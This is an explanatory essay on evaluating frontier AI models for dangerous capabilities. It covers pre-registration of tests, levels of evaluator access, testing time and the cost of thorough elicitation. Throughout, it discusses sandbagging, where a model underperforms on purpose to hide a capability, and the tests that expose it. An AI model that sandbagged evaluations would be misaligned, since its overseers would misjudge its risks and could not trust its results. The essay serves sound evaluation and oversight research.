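In August, after a few days of internal tests of a model called Astra, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical hacking capabilities. This conclusion is much easier to defend than a finding that Astra lacked those capabilities, because OpenAI didn't have to explain any of the model's failures. An interface fault or sandbagging could only have made Astra look weaker than it was.

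Outsiders often can't tell how developers chose the tests they report. *PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues) found that some of the largest developers say very little in recent system cards about why they include certain tests, or whether they ran others and left them out. It proposes pre-registration, in which evaluators record their plan before testing and later explain any departures from it. For Model X, the plan could specify which scaffolds the evaluators will use, how large a gain in score counts as evidence of interface failure, and when they will stop trying to raise the score. The developer couldn't then try five scaffolds and report only the lowest score.

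### What access each test needs

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access to a model into three levels. With black-box access, evaluators can send prompts and read the outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information and the ability to fine-tune. White-box access includes full use of the model's internal activity and more control over training.

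| Test | What the evaluator needs | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Control tasks and changed interface | Control of the scaffold, generous usage limits | Black-box |
| Ruling out refusal | A helpful-only version, filters switched off | Black-box |
| Transcript review | Full logs, including the model's reasoning | Black-box |
| Checking whether a filter stepped in | The filters' responses to prompts and outputs | Grey-box |
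| Fine-tuning on correct examples | Training on the evaluator's own data, without filters | Grey-box |
| Scoring by probability | The probabilities of possible outputs | Grey-box |
| Noise injection, or changing the internal state | The parameters, or tools for altering the model as it runs | White-box |

Outside evaluators often get only black-box access, and sometimes even that is limited. Without fine-tuning, a team testing Model X would have to stop after the control tasks, when it would estimate a 79% chance that the skill is missing and a 12% chance that the model is sandbagging. OpenAI has offered fine-tuning access to outsiders in the past. But as of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

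Testing time is also short. The UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, had a week or less to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is considered appropriate for most tests. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* says that automated tests take a few days, elicitation tailored to the model takes one to two weeks, and a full expert investigation can take several. The institute also wrote that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to be close to eliciting a model's full capabilities.

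The Code does not clearly entitle outside evaluators to fine-tune a model. Charnock and colleagues place fine-tuning one level above the minimum they think the Code requires. On that reading, a developer could comply without allowing fine-tuning, the test that best separates sandbagging from a missing capability. But the Code lists fine-tuning among its examples of elicitation and holds outside evaluations to the same standards as internal ones, so a reading that requires developers to allow it is also reasonable.

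Developers have some good reasons to limit evaluators' access. A malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model to plan an attack, and output probabilities can reveal details of a model's design. Supervising outsiders also takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues reply that developers can let evaluators fine-tune through an interface that keeps the parameters on the company's servers, and can use temporary accounts, activity logs and confidentiality agreements. These measures seem adequate for fine-tuning. White-box access is riskier because evaluators could use it to reconstruct parts of the model.

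Under Anthropic's current policy, outside reviewers receive a nearly unredacted risk report and have 30 days to comment on it publicly. They can spot a missing control task or a weak argument, but this process doesn't give them the model to test.

### The case against full elicitation

Thorough elicitation is expensive and slow. METR designed its protocol to take less than a month and cost less than $2 million. At that limit, ten evaluations a year would cost $20 million, and METR thinks a much higher figure might become a significant expense for the smallest frontier developers. A month is a long delay when competitors are releasing models. Anthropic found that testing every three months led its teams to favour frequency over thoroughness, so it moved to a six-month schedule.

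Elicitation can also overstate the danger, as when evaluators tune a scaffold on the exercises they use for the final score, or when experts with unlimited computing time get results that no plausible attacker could. An occasional success may also mean little in practice. METR scores its tasks by average success because most of them are routine steps that an autonomous model would have to complete reliably. A model that completes each step 10% of the time has almost no chance of completing a dozen in a row.

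Evaluators can answer the complaints about overstatement by keeping separate exercises for the final score and matching their effort to that of the attackers in the risk model. For a weapon that has to work only once, though, a 10% success rate is alarming, and METR's averages would be the wrong measure.

The effort is harder to avoid, but a developer has to make it only if it wants to claim that the model is incapable. It can instead assume that the capability is present and apply the safeguards, as OpenAI did with GPT-5 in biology. The UK AI Security Institute saves effort by starting with automated tests and investigating further when the results are worrying. However, a broken interface produces reassuring results, so the investigation stops before anyone finds the fault. Adding a few control tasks to the first round would reduce this problem with little extra work.

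METR considers a month of failed elicitation "moderately good evidence" that nobody else will make huge gains without a large effort. The team may still have missed a simple trick, and methods will improve. For misuse, the developer can at least compare its month of work with the effort an attacker could make. For a model that might act on its own, the developer has no such comparison for judging when it has done enough. After the first month, the developer would probably do better to spend the money on monitoring and access controls that still work if the finding is wrong.
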